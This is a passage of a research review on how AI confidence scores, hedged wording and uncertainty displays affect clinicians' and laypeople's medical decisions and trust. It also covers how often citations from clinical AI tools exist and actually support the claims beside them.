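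### Time and attention

Clinicians in the breast study took about 50% longer to decide when they saw a low confidence score than when they saw no score (p = 0.009). A high score made almost no difference to decision time. Designers would want this pattern, because clinicians spend the extra time on the cases where the AI is least certain.

Pharmacists who saw the histogram were faster than those who saw plain advice in all four kinds of case, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per bottle. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, for example, they took 7.6 seconds, compared with 9.3 for the plain-advice group. Lester and colleagues credit the histogram, but the two groups differed in age and experience. The typical age was 36 in the histogram group and 43 in the plain-advice group. Five of the 15 pharmacists with plain advice had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one of the 15 with the histogram.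 With so few people, those differences could account for the gap in speed.

Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track where the pharmacists looked. The pharmacists spent a median of 0.92 seconds looking at the photograph of the filled bottle when they were shown the histogram, and 0.80 seconds with either plain advice or no AI. The extra time may mean that they were rechecking the pills, which would be useful, or that the histogram was hard to interpret. When the histogram was shown, they looked at it last in 50.6% of trials and at the bottle last in 24.4%. With plain advice, they most often looked at the bottle last (47.7% of trials). Many pharmacists therefore seem to have looked at the pills first and then used the histogram to settle the decision.

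The pharmacists' comments suggest that a display can work even if nobody reads it closely. One pharmacist slowed down whenever the histogram turned red and yellow, and said that "just knowing there's uncertainty, is enough". Another thought the histogram would be too much for people uncomfortable with statistics. A simple warning might have had much the same effect as a histogram of 50 probabilities, but the experiment did not test one.

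In the breast study, adding probabilities to the diagnosis did not clearly change how demanding or stressful the clinicians found the task. Stress rose significantly only in the round that also marked the tumour's location, and because the rounds came in a fixed order, it is hard to say whether the display caused the rise.

### Trust and the clinician's own confidence

Higher trust in a tool is useful only if the tool deserves it. The pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every bottle. At the end of the experiment, trust was higher in the histogram group, with a p-value of 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole experiment was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, but the difference was not significant.

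Trust also changed more with the histogram than with plain advice. It fell further when the AI accepted a misfilled bottle, probably because the histogram had shown high certainty, which made the mistake look worse. It also fell when the AI correctly rejected a misfilled bottle, whereas it rose in the group with plain advice. In 16 of those 22 cases the histogram showed a wide spread of colours, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this made pharmacists doubt the AI's ability. Displaying low confidence may therefore reduce trust somewhat even when the advice is right.

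In the breast study, a low score reduced trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.023). A high score raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = 0.169), although according to the study's abstract, high scores "substantially increased trust".

Clinicians can make more accurate predictions with AI and still trust it less than a familiar tool. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 121 health professionals assessed sore throats remotely. Their predictions of strep throat improved with AI, but they trusted it less than the Centor score, a checklist of symptoms they already knew. Mean trust was 4.95 for the checklist and 4.65 for AI shown with information about its performance. They also asked for more confirmatory tests for patients the AI judged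 negative, at a mean rate of 0.45 compared with 0.30 with the checklist. The AI's advice was always correct in this experiment, so the extra tests could not catch any errors, though they might have with a less reliable AI.

Clinicians' confidence in their own decisions is a separate outcome. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians written records of children who might have autism. For half the cases, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested whether the child met the diagnostic criteria. The software calculated probabilities but did not display them. Clinicians tended to be more confident with the software (p = 0.058), but they were right in 57% of cases with it and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong.

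AI assistance may also reduce clinicians' errors without making them more confident. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which AI helped endoscopists judge very small bowel polyps by eye. The endoscopists made 12% fewer wrong predictions with AI, but they did not diagnose more polyps with high confidence. The certainty of this evidence was low.

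Studies of AI explanations often measure trust and confidence, but they do not isolate the effect of a confidence score. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, compared conventional AI with a system that explained its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. With the explanations, dermatologists trusted the system more and were more confident in their own diagnoses. This was an early sign that extra information about an AI's output affects specialists' attitudes to it, but greater confidence does not show that the diagnoses were better.

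The endoscopy studies that Baydili and colleagues review have the same limitation. In one, 77 endoscopists raised their accuracy from 70.6% to 79.6% with an AI that explained its output, and they rated it more trustworthy than a version without explanations. The gain is relative to working without AI, so most or all of it may come from the AI's diagnosis rather than its explanations.

### When the AI is confident and wrong

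A confidence score helps if clinicians follow the AI more when it is probably right and less when it is probably wrong. However, clinicians who do this are also more likely to follow wrong answers that have high scores.

The table shows this with invented numbers. In 100 cases, the clinician's first answer differs from the AI's and exactly one of the two is right. The AI is right in 60 of these cases. When no score is shown, clinicians adopt the AI's answer half the time. When a score is shown, they adopt it 80% of the time if the score is high and 20% of the time if it is low.

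| Score and AI's answer | Cases | Clinician right in the end, no score | Clinician right in the end, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, AI right | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| High, AI wrong | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Low, AI right | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Low, AI wrong | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| All cases | 100 | 50 | 68 |

With the score, clinicians make 68 right decisions instead of 50. Relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 70% and relative self-reliance from 50% to 65%, so both kinds of error become less common. But in the ten cases where the AI is confident and wrong, clinicians keep their right answer only twice instead of five times. Similarly, in the 2019 electrocardiogram study, the certainty index helped overall, but clinicians did worse when it was very high.

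All the benefit in this example depends on discrimination, meaning how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the score is high in 60% of cases whether the AI is right or wrong, which is close to how older language models rated their own answers to exam questions. If clinicians respond to the score as before, they are right in 51 cases, almost the same as with no score. That total hides the harm from confident errors. There are now 24 of these, and clinicians avoid about five, compared with 12 if they had seen no score.

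How much clinicians adjust also matters. The example assumes a large shift, from 80% to 20%. In the breast study, agreement differed between high and low scores by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so even an excellent score might have changed few diagnoses. Rezaeian and colleagues cite a study outside medicine that found a stronger reaction, in which pilots who saw continually updated confidence were less likely to follow a system's recommendations blindly. Those pilots could compare changing values, whereas a clinician who asks a single question sees one number.

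### Experts and novices

A low score signals that clinicians should rely less on the AI, but not what they should rely on instead. Specialists can use their own judgement, but novices may have little experience to draw on, so a low score is useful to them mainly as a reason to ask a colleague or look something up.

The 2024 chest X-ray study fits this reasoning. When the AI's certainty was low, an explanation of its advice helped experts but not non-experts. Experts presumably knew enough to judge whether the explanation made sense.

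The wider evidence on expertise is mixed, and most of it comes from studies that showed AI advice without a confidence score. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. Experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts in five of the ten studies that measured this, and the other five found no clear difference. In two studies, experts were also less likely to follow incorrect advice. This scepticism protects experts from the AI's mistakes but also makes them miss some of its corrections.

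Baydili and colleagues describe a study of pancreatic lesions in which AI raised the accuracy of novice endoscopists from 69% to 90%. But in the autism study by Leroy and colleagues, when the AI's advice was incorrect, trainees were right 0% of the time, while clinicians who had completed their training were right 67% of the time. The reported percentages imply only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so one more correct answer from a trainee would have changed 0% to 25%.

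Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's. A high confidence score would probably influence these clinicians most, and they are also the least able to tell when the score is too high.

Expertise depends on the question as well as the person. An experienced surgeon may be closer to a novice when asking about a blood-pressure drug, and most of the questions surgeons asked OpenEvidence were of this kind. The favourable results with specialists working in their own field may therefore not apply to many of the questions clinicians ask a written-answer tool.

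### From images to written answers

The AI systems in these experiments chose from a fixed list, such as healthy, benign or malignant, so a score had an obvious meaning. A written answer might recommend a drug, a dose, a duration and a follow-up test, each with a different chance of being wrong. A clinician who sees "85%" beside such an answer cannot tell which part it refers to, and may apply it to every part.

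Written answers are also harder to check. When the histogram showed that the AI was uncertain, the pharmacists could look at the pills again in a second or two. A physician who doubts a written recommendation has to open the cited trial or search for another source, which can take minutes. A low score may therefore lead to less checking than it did in the experiments, or the physician may just discard the answer.

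There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians use a language model's confidence well. Jackson and colleagues' review, whose search ended on 1 May 2025, included 45 studies. Three used language models and two examined displayed certainty, but none did both. Ba Srada and colleagues searched until 1 August 2026 for studies of AI in remote consultations for adults, and none of the six they included tested a displayed confidence score. Their review was narrow, so relevant trials may exist in other areas of medicine, but there is not yet enough evidence to estimate the effect.

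Trials of language models without a displayed confidence score suggest that adding one could help. In one trial that Ba Srada and colleagues describe, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with either GPT-4 or their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with usual resources, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with usual resources. The physicians evidently did not make full use of the model's better answers. A confidence score that separated right answers from wrong ones might have helped them, but the trial did not test this.

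Some findings probably carry over to written answers. A visible warning is likely to make clinicians cautious about a paragraph as well as a scan, and a confident error is likely to be persuasive in either. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how often the AI is wrong, how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and how easily clinicians can check. The effects may also change as clinicians get used to the score, but only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review followed clinicians' decisions over time, and only two took place in real clinical settings. In an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies cited by Baydili and colleagues, AI helped endoscopists find more precancerous polyps in the first three procedures of the day but not in later ones, perhaps because they had tired of its alerts. Clinicians may likewise stop noticing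 a percentage that appears beside every answer.

Baydili and colleagues recommend comparing three displays: the AI's output alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and the AI's uncertainty. For written answers, clinicians would also need to record a first decision, and every group should see the same answers so that only the display differs. The hardest part is including enough errors made with high confidence, which are rare in a good system. The pharmacist experiment had only two per participant, even though its AI was deliberately weakened.

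## Does it matter how doubt is worded and where it is attached?

A tool can express doubt in words instead of a percentage, as in "I'm not sure, but three days seem to be enough." It can attach the doubt to the whole answer, to one step of the reasoning or to a single word. Two experiments found that these choices affect how people use an AI's medical answers, but the participants in both were laypeople, and clinicians may react differently.

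### First-person and impersonal hedges

There was little research on how an AI should word its doubt when *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges, which are phrases that weaken a statement. It compared first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", with impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The researchers recruited 404 people in the United States online and gave each person eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three groups read eight answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge. The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

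| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy significantly compared with no hedges (p < 0.01). Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person wording is better. The people without AI did best overall, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. They also searched the internet for almost every question, while the people given unhedged AI answers rarely did.

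First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of all the AI's answers, while impersonal hedges mainly affected the answers they were attached to. When the AI was wrong and its answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. Kim and colleagues had not planned the analysis of right and wrong answers in advance, so this explanation of how the two wordings differ is tentative.

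Hedging can also reduce accuracy when the answer is right. An impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. By these figures, an impersonal hedge raises overall accuracy only for answers with less than about a 57% chance of being right. If physicians reacted in the same way, a tool that was usually right would make their decisions worse by hedging every answer.

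### A bar, a diagram or red words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) kept the answer text the same and varied how finely the display broke down the AI's doubt. They recruited 192 people, 48 per group, screening for US residents with a university degree who had used language models before and did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers written in advance by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the links in the answer or search Google.

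One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a single bar for the whole answer, with a red section showing the amount of doubt. The researchers got this figure by asking the model to rate its response from 0% to 100%.

The third group saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a central claim and several arguments as linked nodes, each with its own uncertainty. The model had split its response into these parts, labelled each argument as supporting or attacking the claim, and rated every part. The researchers then adjusted the ratings with a published method.

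The fourth group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. These figures came from the model's token probabilities, combined for each word:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the word and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. As with "anticholinergic toxicity", near-certain later tokens can hide doubt about the first one. Participants could point at a word to see its figure, and could also hide the shading below a threshold they chose.

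| | No display | Bar for whole answer | Diagram of steps | Red words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

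None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, the time people took or their confidence in the AI's answers. Red words increased agreement with the AI (odds ratio 1.62, p ≤ 0.05). Agreement rose by 5.9 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.6 when it was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

The bar and the diagram did not significantly change agreement, but both made participants less confident in their own answers, by 0.23 standard deviations with the bar and 0.40 with the diagram. Some loss of confidence was probably justified, since participants got about a third of the questions wrong and still rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5.

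The diagram also reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display (odds ratio 0.42, p < 0.05), and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2% (p < 0.05). They reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74.3% compared with 67.5%). How far link clicks fell is uncertain, because the paper's separate estimates for right and wrong AI answers, 11.8% and 20.4%, are both well below its overall figure of 31.8%.

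People with the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. People with the bar also reported more internet searches when the AI was wrong. The groups with red words or no display showed no significant difference of this kind. The coarser displays may therefore have prompted people to check more when the AI was wrong, but not enough to improve their final answers.

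The experiment compared each of three displays with no display on ten measures, for a total of 30 comparisons. If the displays had no effect, one or two comparisons would probably still reach p < 0.05. Villavicencio and colleagues describe six that reached this threshold, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain the higher agreement with red words.

### Why finer detail did not make people more careful

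Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading some words red reassured people about the rest of the text. If three words in a paragraph are red, the others may look as if someone has checked them. But token probabilities measure how likely each word was to come next, according to the model, not whether the statement is true. A model may split its probability between "often" and "usually" and then assign a high probability to a wrong dose, so the shading would highlight the harmless word but not the dose. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, but others called it "visual noise".

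The diagram seems to have replaced checking. One participant did not verify an answer because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information". The same model wrote the claim, the arguments for and against it, and the ratings, so reading the arguments is not an independent check, though it may feel like one. If the model had the facts wrong, the diagram could easily repeat the mistake in every node.

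The scores were also unreliable, because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of current models. Several participants noticed that the stated certainty did not match the quality of the answers. Even participants who checked the answers often missed the errors. One reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Physicians would probably recognise more errors, at least on familiar topics, so a display that prompts checking could help them more than it helped these participants.

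Detail may not be the only cause of the differences. Each display used its own calculation and design, so the red words may have failed because token probabilities were the wrong measure. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real tools would also need different methods for different levels of detail. To isolate the effect of detail, a study would have to derive all three displays from the same set of scores.

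It is also unclear why a hedge raised accuracy in the 2024 experiment and a bar did not in this one. The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so it was hard to miss. The later participants were also more sceptical, accepting 52% of the wrong answers when shown no sign of uncertainty, compared with 67% in the earlier study. That left less overreliance for a display to correct.

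### What clinicians understand by "possible"

Clinicians know words of probability from radiology and pathology reports, but they interpret them very differently. Da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Radiologists placed "possible" anywhere from 2 to 9 and "probably" anywhere from 3 to 10. Agreement on the rankings was low (kappa between 0.10 and 0.35).

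The two groups' averages were much closer. "Probably" averaged 7.75 among radiologists and 8.03 among referring physicians. The gap was wider for "possible", at 6.93 and 7.79. For referring physicians, "possible" was almost as strong as "probably" and stronger than "suspicious", which averaged 7.44. A radiologist who chose "possible" to convey serious doubt could easily have been misunderstood.

Readers of pathology reports also disagree about what phrases expressing uncertainty mean. Galloway, in *The Interpretation of Phrases Used to Describe Uncertainty in Pathology Reports*, found that consultant pathologists took "in keeping with" to mean anything from 25% to 100% certainty. In *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports*, 160 physicians also varied widely in how they interpreted such phrases, although as a group they put six phrases in a clear order, and pathologists did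 not differ significantly from treating physicians. Agreement on average does little for a patient whose physician reads a phrase differently from the pathologist who wrote it.

Hashim's 2024 systematic review selected five terms that studies had found people to interpret fairly consistently. "Likely" meant about a 70% chance (range 60% to 80%), and "possible" meant about 40% (range 30% to 60%). "Possible" is a doubtful choice, though. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which it had the widest spread of interpretations of any common probability term, because some people take it to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%.

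A standard vocabulary could help. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (2026) links "consistent with" to a probability above 90%, "suggestive of" to about 75%, "possible" to about 50% and "less likely" to below 25%. There is some evidence that careful wording removes avoidable doubt. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (2026), researchers reassessed the wording of scan reports against defined levels of certainty, and the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0% without anyone looking at the scans again.

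But readers who are given a definition do not necessarily adopt it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research on the terms used in climate reports, which found that giving people a table of the terms' numerical meanings made their interpretations only slightly more consistent. A tool could instead print the number beside the word each time, as in "likely (about 70%)", provided its developer has measured that number.

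Another difficulty is that a language model's stronger wording may not go with a higher probability. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability behind each phrase that older OpenAI models used. For GPT-4o on science questions, "I think" had an average of 0.71 and "very likely" 0.36. For GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, "likely" had 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. Averages this extreme may come from very few uses, and newer models may do better. A developer who lets a model choose its own hedges should check whether its stronger wording goes with more accurate answers.

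### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

An answer that cites its source can also leave out doubt that the source expressed clearly. Suppose a guideline says three days of antibiotics are "probably enough" for a bladder infection, and the tool writes "Three days are enough." The drug and duration are right and the citation is real, but the answer is more certain than the guideline.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often this happens when models rewrite clinical notes in *Possible or Definite?*. They collected 1,200 hospital discharge notes, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used software to find 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and a phrase showing its certainty, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". They sorted the phrases into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and mentioned only as something to check. Three lighter models from 2025 then summarised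 each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

With ordinary instructions, the models left out about half the findings or more. They preserved the level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of the findings they kept, and turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. They made a finding less certain than the source at most 2.2% of the time. Summaries for clinicians preserved the level of certainty somewhat better than those for patients.

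Telling the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain helped, but the best result was still only 62.5%. That model turned almost a quarter of the findings it kept into definite statements. The models recognise hedges much better than they preserve them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78.4% of the time, though it did worst on "possible". They suggest that models learn to drop hedges because they are trained on text in which writers had removed them for simplicity.

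These rates also include plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", which made up 35% of the pairs. The software also made mistakes, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged only 82% of a sample of 891 pairs correct. The models were not answering questions from medical literature, and stronger models may preserve more. A developer can test for the same fault by comparing the certainty of each sentence in an answer with that of the passage it cites.

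The loss of hedges also makes any remaining "probably" harder to interpret. It may come from the guideline, or the model may have added it because it had low confidence in its own answer. A physician who wants to resolve the doubt needs to know where it came from.

### Naming the reason and stating the assumptions

A tool can make its doubt clearer by giving the reason for it. If it says "Without a chest X-ray, pneumonia cannot be excluded" instead of "Pneumonia is possible", the physician knows which test is missing and can order the X-ray or enter a result that the tool did not have.

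Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) give higher marks for this kind of statement in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. On their five-point scale, a general caution such as "please consult a doctor" scores 2, and naming the source of doubt, as in the X-ray example, scores 3. To score 5, an answer must separate established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions, explain the important sources of doubt and, where relevant, suggest a proportionate next step. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters apply the scale consistently or whether higher-scoring answers are more useful to clinicians.

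The tool can also state its assumptions. For the 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection, it could write above its advice: "Assumes normal kidney function, no fever and no infection in the past month." If she had the same infection four weeks ago, her physician can see that the advice may not apply. A confidence score would not show this, because the answer could be correct for the patient the tool assumed.

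UpToDate Expert AI writes its answers from the UpToDate reference work. Its vendor, Wolters Kluwer, says in *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers* that each response clearly states its assumptions and prompts clinicians to add missing details, such as other illnesses or whether the patient is in intensive care. Wolters Kluwer gives no data there on how often clinicians notice a wrong assumption or whether their decisions improve.

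The 2024 hedging experiment offers some indirect support for stating the reason for uncertainty. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought it hedged to avoid liability or appear more human, and people who believe that have little reason to check the answer. The wording also influenced their guesses. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, although the hedges were random in both. Stating the reason would at least replace this guesswork, but the experiment did not test whether it would improve decisions.

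The diagram experiment suggests that a plausible explanation can make people feel they don't need to check. This is probably less of a danger when the reason refers to something outside the answer, such as an X-ray or a blood test, because the physician can't get the result by reading more of the AI's text. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Even so, a statement that the case contains no chest X-ray is useful because the physician can check it against the record.

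Researchers could also fairly easily test whether stating a tool's assumptions helps physicians spot bad advice. They could give physicians written cases in which one assumption is false for the patient, show the assumptions to half of the physicians, and count how many in each group reject the advice. They should also include cases in which every assumption holds, because a long list of conditions might make physicians reject good advice too.

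## Do the cited sources exist and support the answer?

A physician who doubts an AI's answer can open the sources it cites, but this helps only if the sources exist and support the answer. Tools that search a document collection before writing now rarely invent references. It is less certain that the references support the sentences beside them, and researchers have measured this far less often for the tools clinicians use most.

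### Four tests for a citation

A sound citation passes four tests, and each takes more work to check than the one before.

| Test | The citation passes if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | the document exists and the details given lead to it | look it up in a database |
| Relevance | the document is about the subject of the question | read the title and abstract |
| Content | the document addresses the particular claim | find the passage |
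| Reading | the answer reports that passage correctly | compare numbers, patients and caveats |

Suppose the tool in the invented bladder-infection case says that longer courses of antibiotics "cause more side effects" and cites a trial. The trial is listed in PubMed, the US government's index of medical literature, so the citation passes the existence test. The trial compared three days of treatment with seven in older women with bladder infections, so the citation also passes the relevance test. But the researchers recorded only whether the infection cleared, not side effects. The citation therefore fails the content test, although the statement may well be true. A physician who read only the title would probably assume that the trial supported the statement.

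Now suppose the researchers did count side effects and found them in 12% of women after seven days of treatment and 10% after three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The citation would pass the content test but fail the reading test, because the trial doesn't show that longer courses cause more side effects.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that the general public sees above search results. In one real example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

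*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that ordinary citation displays often show only whether a source exists, and not always reliably. It also addresses whether the source suits the user's circumstances, which none of the four tests covers.

### Invented references and irrelevant ones

Language models that write references from memory often get them wrong. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* examined 45 references that ChatGPT had presented as PubMed-indexed. Only 11 fully matched PubMed's records, 19 existed but had clear errors in their details, and the researchers could not verify the other 15 as valid PubMed-indexed articles.

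A tool that searches first can copy the details from the documents it finds, which removes most of this problem. In the largest check of a clinical tool, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned, about 33 per prompt. They found attribution errors in three abstracts but confirmed no fabricated references. With a sample this large, the true fabrication rate for similar prompts is therefore probably below 0.1%. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. However, Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims, so their result doesn't show how it would do on the content and reading tests.

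A smaller study, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, compared OpenEvidence with four older general models on surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but could fully verify only 0% to 15% of those from the general models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the general models, fabricated none of its 40 references, but 34 of them mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it.

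A model may still cite badly when asked for citations. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave three models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases that are easy to confuse. They told the models to give a PubMed ID for every clinical claim, then looked up each ID.

| Model | Different PubMed numbers | Relevant | Real paper, wrong field | No such paper |
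|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a guessed number usually belongs to some real paper. Many of these "real but irrelevant" citations are therefore probably invented numbers that happen to match real papers. A working link is weak evidence of a good citation unless the title also fits. The relevance test was also lenient, because any paper on a neuromuscular disease passed, whatever its content.

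Ahmed and colleagues blame the models' reliance on memory, so their figures are not a fair estimate for tools that search. They also tested their own system, which writes from a database of facts linked to PubMed records. All 203 of its PubMed citations were relevant. A comparison system that received much the same source material as plain text gave no verifiable citations, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the structure of the database is necessary. But a fairer comparison would have left the PubMed numbers in the plain text, because without them that system had none to copy.

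### How software checks support

Checking support by hand is slow, because someone has to read each source with a particular sentence in mind. Most large audits therefore use software. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a typical sequence for answers that quote their sources:

1. The software removes the citation markers, notes where they were, and splits the answer into sentences.
2. A language model picks out the sentences that make at least one checkable clinical claim.
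3. The software checks whether each of these sentences has a citation, and whether the quoted words appear in the source.
4. A second request to a language model asks how much of the claim the quotation supports.

One sentence can contain several claims. "Three days are enough, and longer courses cause more side effects" contains two, and a trial might support only the first. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that each claim in a long answer needs its own check against the sources.

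The resulting percentage depends heavily on what counts as support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, had a language model compare real citations with the claims they accompanied. The language model rated 41.2% of 3,342 such citations from DeepSeek-V4 as supporting the claim and 45.8% as partly supporting it. A vendor could therefore report 41% or, by counting partial support, 87%.

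Ahmed and colleagues report 99% "claim-support agreement" for their own system, meaning that the abstract did not contradict the claim in 99% of the 200 claim-abstract pairs tested. GPT-4.1, which judged the pairs, found that the abstract directly established the claim in only 53% of them. In most of the others, the abstract was on the right topic but did not state the claim. Some of those claims may appear in the full papers, which GPT-4.1 did not see.

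Software can agree fairly well with physicians about whether a source supports a claim. SourceCheckup, the best-known checker, agreed with a consensus of three US physicians 88% of the time, according to the preprint that introduced it, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). Ahmed and colleagues cite another system, VeriFact, which reached 92.7% agreement with clinicians on claims about patients' records.

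Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits how high these figures can go. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to judge whether answers met criteria that physicians had written. The software matched the majority vote of three other physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments. In a similar comparison of each physician with the other two, agreement averaged 92.3%. Agreement was weakest on whether an answer had applied evidence correctly to the patient, with a kappa of 0.70 for the software and 0.48 to 0.69 for individual physicians. This task is close to the reading test, but the software graded answers rather than checking citations.

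A checker also needs the text of the source. Ahmed and colleagues found that language models rated fabricated citations as valid when judging answers without that text.

### What an imperfect checker does to the numbers

The study of Google's AI Overviews shows how much a checker's errors can matter. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open program that labels statements as supported or unsupported, and it labelled 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. They then checked 100 statements by hand and found HallOumi too strict. The human coders, who had no clinical training, judged 67 statements supported, but HallOumi labelled only 51 of those (76.1%) as supported. It wrongly labelled three of the other 33 (9.1%) as supported.

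These two rates give a corrected estimate. If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept 76.1% of that share and 9.1% of the rest:

0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s) = 0.471, so s ≈ 0.567

The corrected figure is therefore 56.7%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, largely because it depends on only 100 hand-checked statements.

The same errors would be a problem if a tool used such a checker to warn clinicians. Suppose the cited sources support 950 of every 1,000 statements a good tool makes. With HallOumi's error rates, the checker would wrongly flag about 227 of these and correctly flag about 45 of the 50 unsupported ones. Only about one warning in six would be right, and clinicians would probably soon ignore them. A checker this strict is more useful for helping developers compare two versions of a tool than for warning clinicians about individual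 sentences.

### How often the source supports the statement

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven language models' answers to 800 common medical questions (*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, *Nature Communications*, April 2025). Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted them. Search helped, but about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

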